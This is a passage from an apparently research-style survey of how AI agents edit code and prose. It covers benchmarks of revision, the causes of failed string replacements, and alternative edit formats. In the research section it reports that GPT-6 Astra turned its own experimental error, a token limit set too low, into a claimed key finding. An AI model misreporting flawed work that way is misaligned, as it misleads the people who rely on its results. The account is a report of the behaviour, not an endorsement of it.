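Yang and colleagues mention that an autoregressive model can get around Theorem 6 and follow the edits if it periodically writes out the current state of the text. They consider this too contrived for practical training. But an agent that views its file after an edit gets the same benefit in its normal work. The harness applies the edit, and the view puts the resulting text into the context, so the model doesn't have to compute the new text and only needs to follow the edits made since the last view.

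This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues didn't study file-editing agents, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The theorem guarantees that each model will fail on some input, but it doesn't specify how long the list of edits must be. The autoregressive model in the graph experiment had eight layers, and a large model with many more might follow dozens of edits without rereading. It could also work out the current text in its hidden reasoning, which would be another form of restatement. Finally, the hard cases in the proof come from shifting positions, which arise when a model inserts text by line number. String replacement instead finds a passage by its wording, which stays the same when text above it moves.

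Rereading also uses up context. Ten string replacements in the sales script take about 560 tokens, but viewing the whole file after each one adds 40,000 in total. Fifty such views would fill a 200,000-token context. Viewing only the lines around each edit uses fewer tokens, but the model then has to reconstruct the rest of the file from older views.

Rereading also doesn't give the agent the reusable memory of Theorem 4. The agent can erase text in the file, but every view adds to the context, so the run as a whole has the same budget as if nothing could be erased. To change that, the harness would have to discard old material, for instance by starting a fresh context with only the task and the current file. The file could then serve as the pencilled grid, which the model reads and changes without keeping the previous version in context. Reusable memory matters for long searches with many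 dead ends, but much less for a missing import or an overstated thesis, where a single replacement is enough.

### Edits in the model's own token stream

In the agents described so far, the model learns the edit format as a convention on top of ordinary text. Robinson's *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) builds editing into the model itself. Diab's Reviser also does this, but by moving a cursor. Robinson's model writes a text from left to right and can then append a short edit program. Separate software, called the interpreter, applies the program and returns the revised text.

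The main novelty is how the program refers to a passage. The model writes a pointer token that gives a role, such as "start of replacement", and an added part of the network scores the earlier positions and picks one as the address. The model therefore doesn't have to quote the old text or write out a number. To correct "She walk to school", it writes six tokens: one to open a replacement, two pointers to the first and last tokens to replace (here the same token), the new word, and two closing marks. All addresses refer to the original text, so they don't shift as the interpreter applies the edits.

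The five operations are insert, delete, replace, copy and move. A move takes four tokens, however long the passage is, plus the marks that open and close the program. The model doesn't have to write the passage out again, as it would with string replacement, so it can't alter the passage by accident.

Robinson trained models of up to 1.389 billion parameters, partly on ordinary web text and partly on damaged passages, each followed by the program that repairs it. When tested on 1,000 new damaged passages, the largest model wrote a program that the interpreter could apply in 90.53% of cases, but restored the original text exactly in only 5.27%. Comparison models that wrote addresses as ordinary numbers produced no valid programs, but Robinson doesn't take this as evidence against textual patches in general.

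Finding the right place to edit was only part of the difficulty. When Robinson gave one trained copy of the model the correct positions, its rate of exact repairs rose to only 7.3%. Giving it the correct operations as well raised the rate to 8.4%, so most of the remaining failures must have come from the new text itself.

After further training on grammar correction, the model made more useful edits. Of 5,000 sentences, it improved 619 and made 382 worse, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. When Robinson accepted only small, high-confidence edits, 880 sentences changed, of which 68% improved and 16% got worse. GPT-5 Mini belongs to the same model family that supplied some of the training edits, and no human checked its verdicts.

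In one experiment, Robinson tested whether a model takes account of a correction when the old draft stays in the context. Robinson damaged the opening of 540 documents, appended a correct repair program, and measured how well the model predicted the next 128 tokens of the undamaged document. The damaged opening was still there, so the program could help only if the model took account of it. Compared with an empty program, the repair made each token about 2% more probable on average. Most of that gain also appeared with a sham program that left the opening wrong, and the true repair's advantage over the sham was about 0.6%. The damage had done little harm to the predictions, so a repair could not improve them much. The model does seem to take account of the correction itself, but the effect is small.

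The largest model with edit training predicted ordinary text about 1.9% worse than a comparable model without it. Robinson did not test agents or contexts longer than 2,048 tokens. Appending a program leaves the old text in place, so the context keeps growing. The interpreter can replace the old text with the revised version, but the model must then reprocess everything from the first change onwards, because its stored calculations for those tokens depend on the old wording. Reprocessing an entire context of 1,792 tokens took 33 milliseconds, which added about 20% to the time needed to write the next 32 tokens, but only 2% to the time needed to write the next 256.

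## Do agents go back and revise what they wrote first?

An agent with an edit tool can change any line it has written, usually with a few dozen tokens, but it won't necessarily do so. What it revises also matters, because some early decisions are much easier to undo than others.

### Shallow and deep decisions

A shallow decision is one that a single edit can undo, leaving the rest of the text as it is. The missing import in the sales script is an example, and so is the title of an essay. A deep decision is one on which much of the later text rests. Suppose that the script stores one total for each customer, and now needs one for each month as well:

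```
totals["Ada"] = 120                # before
totals["Ada"]["2026-03"] = 45      # after
```

Every line that expects a customer's total to be a single number now has to change. If there are 25 such lines and each string replacement takes 56 tokens, the agent can repair them with about 1,400 tokens, roughly a third of what rewriting the file would take. It is harder for the agent to recognise that the first design was wrong and to find every line that depends on it.

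A program's division into modules and an essay's thesis are usually deep decisions, meaning that much of the later text depends on them. In the night bus report, one replacement corrected the claim that the service pays for itself. But if the report had then recommended more buses because they cost the city nothing, the recommendation and its argument would have had to change too.

Early decisions also become harder to change as the text grows, because more of it depends on them. For example, more code depends on the form of the totals in a 400-line script than in a 20-line one. Changing course is therefore easiest near the start, when the agent has the least evidence that anything is wrong.

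### Rebuilding programs from scratch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that leave every design decision to them. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can choose any programming language and file structure. It can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the compiled code or use the internet. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

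Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. All nine models used Mini-SWE-agent, the small harness without an edit tool, so they changed files with shell commands. Each run was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model passed all the tests on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did so on none. The paper dates from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

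To find out how each program grew, Yang, Lieret and colleagues replayed the commands that changed files, such as `sed` and `rm`, and took a snapshot of the file system after every turn. The snapshots are a rough counterpart to the keystroke logs of human writers, with a turn as the unit instead of a keystroke. The results for four of the models differ greatly:

| Model | Commands per run (median) | Share of final code from the largest single edit (median) | Files created (mean) | Changes to existing files (mean) | Files deleted (mean) |
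|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 96% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 157 | 67% | 7.7 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 53% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 868 | 44% | 11.3 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

GPT 5.4 typically wrote nearly the whole program in one turn, early in the run. The paper gives the share written in that turn as 96% in a chart caption and 100% in the main text. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 changed no existing file. A model that couldn't edit would have produced much the same thing, and another model trained on these runs would learn mostly to write a file once and stop.

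Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, built its programs steadily. It alternated between trying out the original program and writing code, somewhat as the graduate students in the Overleaf study alternated between drafting and revising. In a typical program, no single edit supplied as much as half of the code. Claude Opus 4.7 also alternated between trying out the original and writing, but it made far fewer changes to existing files, and one edit usually supplied two thirds of the code.

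Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs also grew gradually, and it was the only one of the four models that deleted many files. It created an average of 61 new files per run, but across all nine models, the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median of three code files. Many of Gemini's files may have been test inputs or scratch work, or a few runs with very many files may have raised the average.

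The agents seldom ran out of time. They chose to submit their work in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, and GPT 5.4 usually stopped with most of its allowance unused. But more revision didn't clearly lead to better programs. Sonnet 4.6 changed existing files more than five times as often as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much per task ($27.09 against $3.81), yet it came close to a full solution on about three tasks, against six for Opus. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they don't support the idea that an agent improves its program just by revising it more often.

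The replays show that a file changed, but not why. Sonnet's 18 changes per run could include a new data structure or all be small bug fixes. GPT 5.4's record is easier to interpret, because with 1.2 changes per run it had little opportunity to redesign anything.

The finished programs give some indirect evidence about deep decisions. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in three code files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15. Although Sonnet revised most often, its solutions still had about a quarter as many functions as the originals, each about one and a half times as long. Having fewer, longer functions isn't necessarily a fault in a short program that nobody will extend.

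Programming language is another deep decision. Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated the tasks with a rule that the new program must be in a different language from the original. The two Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The researchers suggest that models may not reliably identify which language suits a task and their own abilities. If so, the GPT models sometimes chose a poor language when they were free to choose, and a model that writes nearly everything in one turn has little chance to detect the mistake.

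MirrorCode, a similar test from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, has much larger budgets. One model worked on a single task for 19 days at a cost of $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. We can't tell from the length of a run how much of it the model spent reconsidering earlier work, but this run shows that agents don't always write once and stop.

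### When the requirements change

A poor design does little harm until somebody has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own designs. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program to a specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its existing program.

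One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second checkpoint adds two more languages, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to undo that decision or work around it. It isn't told at the start which changes are coming. It also begins each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so it has only the files from its past work.

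Orlanski and colleagues measured two ways in which code gets worse. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple branch or loop. If $CC(f)$ is the complexity of a function $f$ and $SLOC(f)$ is its number of lines of code, then

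$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with complexity 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with complexity 21 and 100 lines. The small ones have a mass of 12 each and the large one has a mass of 210, so erosion is 210/330, or about 0.64. If a programmer splits the large function into five functions with complexity 5 each, erosion falls to zero. The cut-off is crude, since the numerator includes all of a function's mass at complexity 11 but none of it at 10. But the measure does respond to the revision that matters here, reorganising old code instead of adding another branch to it.

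The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are redundant. A line is redundant if it duplicates the structure of code elsewhere in the program or matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, and a line that does both counts once. For example, if a 1,000-line program has 300 duplicated lines and 200 that match a pattern, with 60 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (300 + 200 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.44.

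None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over a run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The agent later replaced this with its own loop, in which seven options each had an almost identical pair of branches. It never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

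The agent went back to its early code and replaced part of it, but the result was harder to extend than before. In the same study, the share of lines that agents changed fell from 97.4% early in a run to 29.5% late. This is weaker evidence that agents are reluctant to revise, because nearly every line is new at the beginning, and a feature of the same size affects a smaller share of a larger program.

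The models that revised most in ProgramBench didn't have the best-organised code in SlopCodeBench. GPT 5.4 had an average erosion of 0.51, while Sonnet 4.6 had 0.75 and Opus 4.7 had 0.76. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and SlopCodeBench ran each model in its own company's harness. Still, the result is another reason not to treat the number of edits as a sign of deeper revision.

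To compare the agents' code with human code, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of 473 open-source Python projects. The projects' current versions had an average verbosity of 0.19 and erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' code. Hobby projects with few followers scored about the same as famous ones. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects.

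The gap in verbosity between agents' code and human code may be partly an artefact, because Orlanski and colleagues designed their patterns to catch the habits of agents. But that can't explain why verbosity rises over a run, since the density of lines that matched the patterns hardly changed while the amount of duplicated code grew by 96%. Per step, verbosity grew about seven times as fast in agents' code as in human code, and erosion about five times as fast. These rates are hard to interpret because a step for an agent is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a step in human code is the interval between two sampled commits, which can contain almost any amount of work.

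Instructions made a large difference to the level of both measures. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that lists bad habits to avoid and another that requires a written plan before any code, and compared them with a plain request to solve the problem:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
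| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | Habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | Habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and about as verbose, but it passed fewer checkpoints. The new prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average, and the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as before. Only GPT 5.4 with the list produced code that improved over the run. Planning first improved the structure less than the list did, perhaps because an agent can plan only for the requirements it has seen.

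### Research and writing

Research also involves early decisions that later work depends on, since the design of an experiment determines the data and the data determine the conclusions. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

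In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a clear example from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It could have changed the limit with one edit and rerun the experiment, but instead it presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The tasks also included drafting short research articles, but Epoch graded the finished work, so the grades don't show how often a model reopened its draft.

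For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The original authors rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day and didn't fundamentally change their approach after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

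The agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews included many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents could have gone back and reworked the papers, but instead they added caveats to the findings they already had. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others suspect "epistemic lock-in", an inability to make productive use of feedback. The study can't settle the question because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

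No study seems to have done for prose what ProgramBench did for code. Such a study would need to replay a writing agent's edits and record how much of each draft came from a single turn, and whether the agent changed the introduction after writing the conclusion. Researchers already have this kind of data for human writers from keystroke logs. Without it for agents, the low rate of revision in some coding models is at most a hint about how models write essays.

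### Undoing a five-year-old decision

A different view is that deep decisions matter less than they used to, because agents can redo large amounts of work. The best example is Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the Zig language in April 2021. In 2026 Sumner moved it from Zig to Rust, porting about 535,000 lines in 11 days as the only engineer supervising Claude. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic had bought Bun and that much of the work used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

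The choice of language is among the most basic decisions in a program that size, yet Sumner was prepared to treat the new version as an experiment. In a comment quoted in a Hacker News discussion, *Bun's experimental Rust rewrite hits 99.8% test compatibility on Linux x64 glibc* (2026), he said there was a very high chance that all the code would be thrown away. Bun kept it. By July, Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

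In a note from May, Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto on the port. Hashimoto argued that the choice of a programming language locks a project in less and less, since Bun could probably switch to any language in a week or two, which makes Rust expendable too.

The port is good evidence that agents can carry out a deep revision, but it took careful preparation. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) lists a written porting guide, an analysis of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, and a trial on three files, which let Sumner find mistakes in the method early. Many agents then worked in parallel. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz counted 276 merges of their work into the main version and about 3,000 commits in the first three days, during which the agents checked separately whether each of 96 components compiled.

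Bun also had a large test suite, so the agents could check that the new program behaved like the old one. A change of thesis has no such check, because the new essay is supposed to make a different argument. And because a port is a translation, it can keep much of the old program's design, including a bad division into modules.

Most importantly, a person decided that the old choice was wrong. According to an account that Willison quotes, Sumner was tired of worrying about crashes and traced them to the way Bun combined two methods of managing memory. Fast rewriting makes such a judgement easier to act on, but somebody still has to make it. The work of rewriting was never much of an obstacle for a 4,000-token essay, since a model can redo it in a minute or two, but the model must first recognise that the thesis has failed.

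People struggle to make that judgement when they don't know what the agent decided. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who asks an agent to control who can see what on a website for reviewing conference papers. The agent's plan hides the reviewers' names from authors, but not the authors' names from reviewers. This choice appears in the middle of a long document, and the programmer accepts the plan without noticing the choice.

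Their tool, Aporia, shows the programmer short yes-or-no questions about such choices, five at a time. It keeps the answers in a list, with tests for each, and the programmer can change an answer later. In a study with 14 programmers, participants used the list to revisit decisions as their designs developed, and they understood the resulting code better than when they used an ordinary planning agent. Aporia therefore makes deep decisions easier to find again, but it relies on the programmer to reconsider them.

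### Why some agents revise so little

On many small tasks, agents probably revise little simply because their first draft is good. That doesn't explain the lack of revision on ProgramBench, where every program failed some of the tests and nearly every agent chose to stop. GPT 5.4 could have kept comparing its program with the original and fixing the differences. It may have revised some of the program in hidden reasoning before writing the file, which a replay of file changes can't detect, but errors remained that further work could have found.

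Another possibility is that models learn to optimise only for the result. If developers reward a model when its code passes the tests, training gives it no incentive to reorganise code that already passes. SlopCodeBench fits this explanation well. A cleaner design would help only at a later checkpoint, which the agent hasn't been shown. A prompt that asked for cleaner code cut GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half, so the model could evidently write better-organised code but didn't do so by default. But a lack of incentive doesn't explain well why agents stopped early in ProgramBench, where more working features would have improved the result.

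The third explanation is anchoring, in which the existing draft leads the model to write more text like it. An agent in a long run still has its first design in its context after changing the file. In SlopCodeBench, however, each checkpoint began without the earlier conversation and the code still got worse, so any anchoring there came from the current files. The two research agents look more like a case of anchoring, since they kept to their approach despite having criticism of it in their context, but they would have done the same if they had no better ideas.

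An experiment could separate these causes. One agent would extend its own program through all the checkpoints, while a second would start from the final specification and an empty folder. If the second agent produced a much better design, the old code would be holding the first one back. A third agent could get the old code and permission to discard it, which would show whether agents keep a poor design because they don't recognise that it is poor or because they assume they should keep it.

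## What goes wrong when an edit cannot be applied as written?

A string replacement usually fails because the old text in the call doesn't match the file. The resulting error uses up one of the agent's turns and adds to its context. An edit that goes through in the wrong place is worse, because the tool reports success.

### Four failed edits

The old text may not be in the file. Here the model has written single quotation marks instead of double ones:

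```
In the file:  report = open(REPORT, "w")
Old text:     report = open(REPORT, 'w')
```

The two lines mean the same in Python, but the harness compares characters. *AT-AT* (2026) reproduces OpenCode's error for this case, "oldString not found in content".

The old text may also occur more than once:

```
Lines 88 and 214:  total = 0
Old text:          total = 0
```

A replacement can fail even when the old text is copied correctly. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used software to build the edits for 97 tasks from the known answers, so the old text was always a correct copy. Eleven of the replacements still failed, all because the old text matched several places. Patches with line numbers never failed, but they used 43% more tokens in total.

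An edit can also change nothing:

```
Old text:  import csv
New text:  import csv
```

The model may have left out the `date` import by mistake. If the harness reports success, the model may continue as if the import were there.

Finally, the file may have changed since the model read it:

```
When read:  ORDERS = "orders.csv"
Now:        ORDERS = "orders-2026.csv"
```

If a line has changed since the model read it, an edit that quotes the old version finds no match. If the change is elsewhere in the file, an exact match still succeeds in Claude Code. The edit tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter and rejects any edit to a file that has changed since the model read it, or that the model has read only in part. This protects against decisions based on an outdated version of the file, but the model must reread the whole file even after an unrelated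 change.

### Where the mismatches come from

To replace a passage, a model has to write out the old text again from its context, which may contain several versions of it. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13% of string replacements by the company's coding assistant failed, compared with under 1% of calls to read or search files. In 77% of the failures, the text the model tried to replace wasn't in the file.

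Many of these mismatches arose because Claude models tend to put spaces on blank lines, and the JetBrains editors that Sweep works with delete those spaces when they save a file. The model's record of its own code therefore stopped matching the file once it was saved. Sweep began to strip the spaces before saving, both from the new text and from the model's record of the call, and the failure rate fell to 8%. The company doesn't report how many edits these rates are based on.

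In *Hashline vs Replace*, the programmer nwyin looked at 20 failed replacements from a small test and found a different mix of causes. About eleven quoted text the model had invented, about eight included line numbers from the file view, and only one had a stray space at the end of a line. No editor was reformatting the files in this test, which may explain why spaces caused so few failures. A harness could easily strip line numbers from the old text, but some leave that to the model.

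Some editing problems start before the model copies the old text. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of coding sessions and lists unstable editing in eleven, typically because of outdated old text, speculative changes or missing dependencies. In three of the sessions, bulk replacements or `sed` commands corrupted the code. A `sed` command does not require its pattern to match exactly one place, so it can damage code where a string replacement would return an error.

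### Failed edits in 4,000 runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, studied what agents do after an edit fails. They ran two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from real problem reports on open-source Python projects. They read a 15% sample of the runs to find recurring patterns, then searched all 4,000 runs for them automatically. Five of the patterns concern edits:

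| Pattern | Definition |
|---|---|
| String not found | The old text isn't in the file |
| Ambiguous target | The old text occurs in several places |
| No-effect edit | The old and new texts are identical |
| Unresolved retry | Several edits to the same file fail in a row, and none succeeds later |
| Edit reversion | The agent undoes an edit that had succeeded |

Unsuccessful runs were longer and more repetitive than successful ones, and contained more of the inefficient patterns. Failed edits may have caused some runs to fail, but a hard task also leads to more edits, and so to more chances for one to fail.

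In one run, SWE-agent with Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, tried 183 string replacements on a single file. All of them failed, and the run ended when it reached its cost limit. On another task, the same agent and model repeated a failed edit twice, then reopened the file, edited a different block and solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, also had long runs, but it spent the extra steps gathering context and running tests. The length and complexity of a run mostly distinguished failure from success for the other three models, but not for Sonnet.

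Edit reversion doesn't belong with the other failures, because the tool did apply the edit. In Liu and colleagues' example, DeepSeek-V3 changed a file, then restored the original after tests failed. They count this as inefficient, but being able to undo a bad change is one of the main reasons to have an edit tool.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns the agent during a run when an action fails or the agent seems stuck. On tasks where runs had repeatedly gone wrong, it raised the share solved by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model. The monitor also warns the agent when it skips its tests, so only part of the gain can come from handling failed edits better.

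In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted edit errors by six models on the same 500 tasks. With ordinary text tools, GPT-5 made 0.8 errors per task, while Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, made 14.2, about 17 times as many. The counts are rough because Kim and colleagues searched the logs for the tool's name followed by "error" or "fail", which could also pick up a successful edit to code that contains one of those words.

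### One developer's comparison of formats

Some models fail mainly because they don't know the format. In February 2026, Can Bölük tested 16 models with three edit tools: OpenAI's patch format, string replacement, and Bölük's own tool, hashline, which gives each line a short tag. For each task, a script took a random file from the JavaScript library React and added a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. The agent got a plain description of the bug, and the script compared the repaired file with the original. The agents did each of the 180 tasks three times.

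Patches did worst for nearly every model, failing 50.7% of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. The weakest models gained the most from switching tools. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline, so its score with patches reflected little of its ability to fix bugs. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer had to retry failed edits.

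These results come from one developer testing their own tool on tiny bugs in a single codebase, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The failure rates for patches also depend on training, since models from companies other than OpenAI may have had little practice with this format.

nwyin repeated the comparison between hashline and string replacement with three models and three programming languages, and found no clear winner. Gemini 3 Flash solved 95% of the Python tasks with string replacement and 70% with hashline, but on TypeScript hashline led by 85% to 80%. There were only 20 tasks per language, so one task is worth five percentage points. nwyin also points out that Bölük's agents got automatic feedback on errors in their code, which may have affected the results. In nwyin's test, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of format.

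### Accepting an inexact match

A harness can accept old text that nearly matches the file. According to Bui, OpenDev's edit tool tries up to nine methods in turn and stops at the first that finds a match. It starts with an exact search, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines. Later methods ignore indentation or convert escape sequences such as `\n`. The loosest look for a passage whose first and last lines match and whose middle is similar enough.

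For one of these methods, when several passages have the right first and last lines, the required similarity is just 0.3. The tool measures it with Python's `SequenceMatcher`, which computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number in both texts. Two passages of 100 characters therefore reach 0.3 with only 30 characters in common.

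Suppose a script has one class for orders and another for refunds, and each has a method that begins with `def total(self):` and ends with `return amount`. If the model misquotes the middle of the orders method, its text might resemble the refunds method more closely. A tool that accepts the closest match would then put the new code in the wrong class and report success. An exact search would have returned an error, and the model could have reread the file.

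Other harnesses set stricter limits. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode has a similarity threshold of 0.65 and a check against matches out of proportion to the old text. Hermes requires 0.80 for its last method. When an edit fails, it shows the model the closest lines, and after three failures it tells the model to rewrite the whole file. Gemini CLI, as its last method, asks a language model to repair the failed edit. These designs are partly copied from one another, since the code for OpenCode includes credits to Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline, and the code for Hermes includes a credit to OpenCode.

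Tolerant matching may not help current models much. nwyin added a modest version, which ignored spaces at the ends of lines and variants of some characters, and it made no difference in 134 edits. The models either copied the old text exactly or got it badly wrong. Matching loose enough to accept the bad copies would also be the most likely to change the wrong passage.

### Better addresses

Instead of accepting a bad copy, a tool can spare the model from copying. Line numbers are the simplest way, but models handle them poorly. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write their changes in different formats, then tested them on five sets of coding tasks:

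| Format | Tasks solved (average) |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch placed by line number | 33.2% |
| The same patch, with line numbers shown in the source | 37.7% |
| Patch placed by surrounding lines | 54.4% |
| Rewriting the functions that change | 57.3% |
| Rewriting functions or the whole file, whichever is shorter | 58.0% |

Patches placed by line number did badly even when the model was given the line numbers. Rewriting complete functions worked about as well as rewriting the whole file. Cheng and colleagues think this is because models have learned from well-formed code and are less suited to producing fragments. When they let the model choose between short edits and a full rewrite, time and cost on long files fell by over 30%.

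Hashline adds a check to the line number. When the model reads a file, each line comes with a tag of two or three characters, computed from the text of the line. For the start of the sales script, the view might look like this:

```
3:f1|import csv
4:0e|
5:a3|ORDERS = "orders.csv"
```

To replace line 3, the model refers to `3:f1` and writes only the new text. If someone has changed the line since the model viewed it, its tag will probably be different, in which case the harness rejects the edit. With tags of two hexadecimal digits, as in Bölük's example, a changed line has about a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its tag. Deleting a long passage takes few tokens because the model needs only the tags of its first and last lines. But the tags make every view longer. At two or three tokens each, they would add about 1,000 tokens to a view of the 400-line script.

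The programmer antirez tried a similar scheme and found that DeepSeek v4 Flash used it effectively and with fewer tokens, although antirez didn't measure the saving.

CODESTRUCT lets the model refer to functions by the names programmers gave them. It parses a file into a syntax tree, a representation of its classes, functions and statements. To delete a function, the model gives the name and the operation. To replace one, it writes the new version without quoting the old. The tool rejects any edit that would leave the file with a syntax error.

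| Model | Edit errors per task, text tools | Edit errors per task, CODESTRUCT | Tasks solved, text tools | Tasks solved, CODESTRUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.01 | 10.23 | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.25 | 11.97 | 13.2% | 13.0% |

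With CODESTRUCT, the more capable models made 76% to 88% fewer errors than with text tools, but the share of tasks they solved rose by only one to five percentage points. With text tools, these models had usually recovered from a failed edit by trying again. GPT-5-nano made more errors with CODESTRUCT but solved twice as many tasks. It gave up without producing any change on 36 of the 500 tasks, down from 233 with text tools.

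CODESTRUCT lets the model read a single function by name as well as edit code, and its gain came from having both tools. When Kim and colleagues removed the reading tool and kept the editing tool, GPT-5-mini solved 56.8% of the tasks, fewer than with ordinary text tools. With only the reading tool, it solved 60.6%, about the same as with text tools.

A syntax tree also requires a file that parses. An essay or a script's header comment has no functions to name, so string replacement remains the more general tool.

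### A separate editor

In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the main model describes the change in ordinary language, for example by naming a function and what should be different in it. A second, cheaper model gets this description and the current file, and writes the edit. It sees only the current version of the file, so it can't confuse it with older ones. A third model finds the relevant parts of a file when the main model needs to read it.

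The second and third roles went to GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the main model on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and three other models on the first 100:

| Main model | Successful edits, ordinary tool | Successful edits, SWE-Edit | Tasks solved, ordinary tool | Tasks solved, SWE-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% | 93.9% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
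| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% | 95.9% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

As with CODESTRUCT, the gain in successful edits was much larger than the gain in tasks solved. With GPT-5, the total cost also fell by 17.9%, mainly because the main model had less to read. Using the separate editor without the separate reader raised the cost by 10.1%, because the main model then looked at more files before giving its instructions.

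Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small editor, Qwen3-8B, to choose between string replacement and rewriting the whole file. In this method, the model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. An edit earned a reward if the resulting file matched the human programmers' version, apart from spacing and comments. The share of successful edits rose from 68.6% to 81.1%, about the level of GPT-5-nano.

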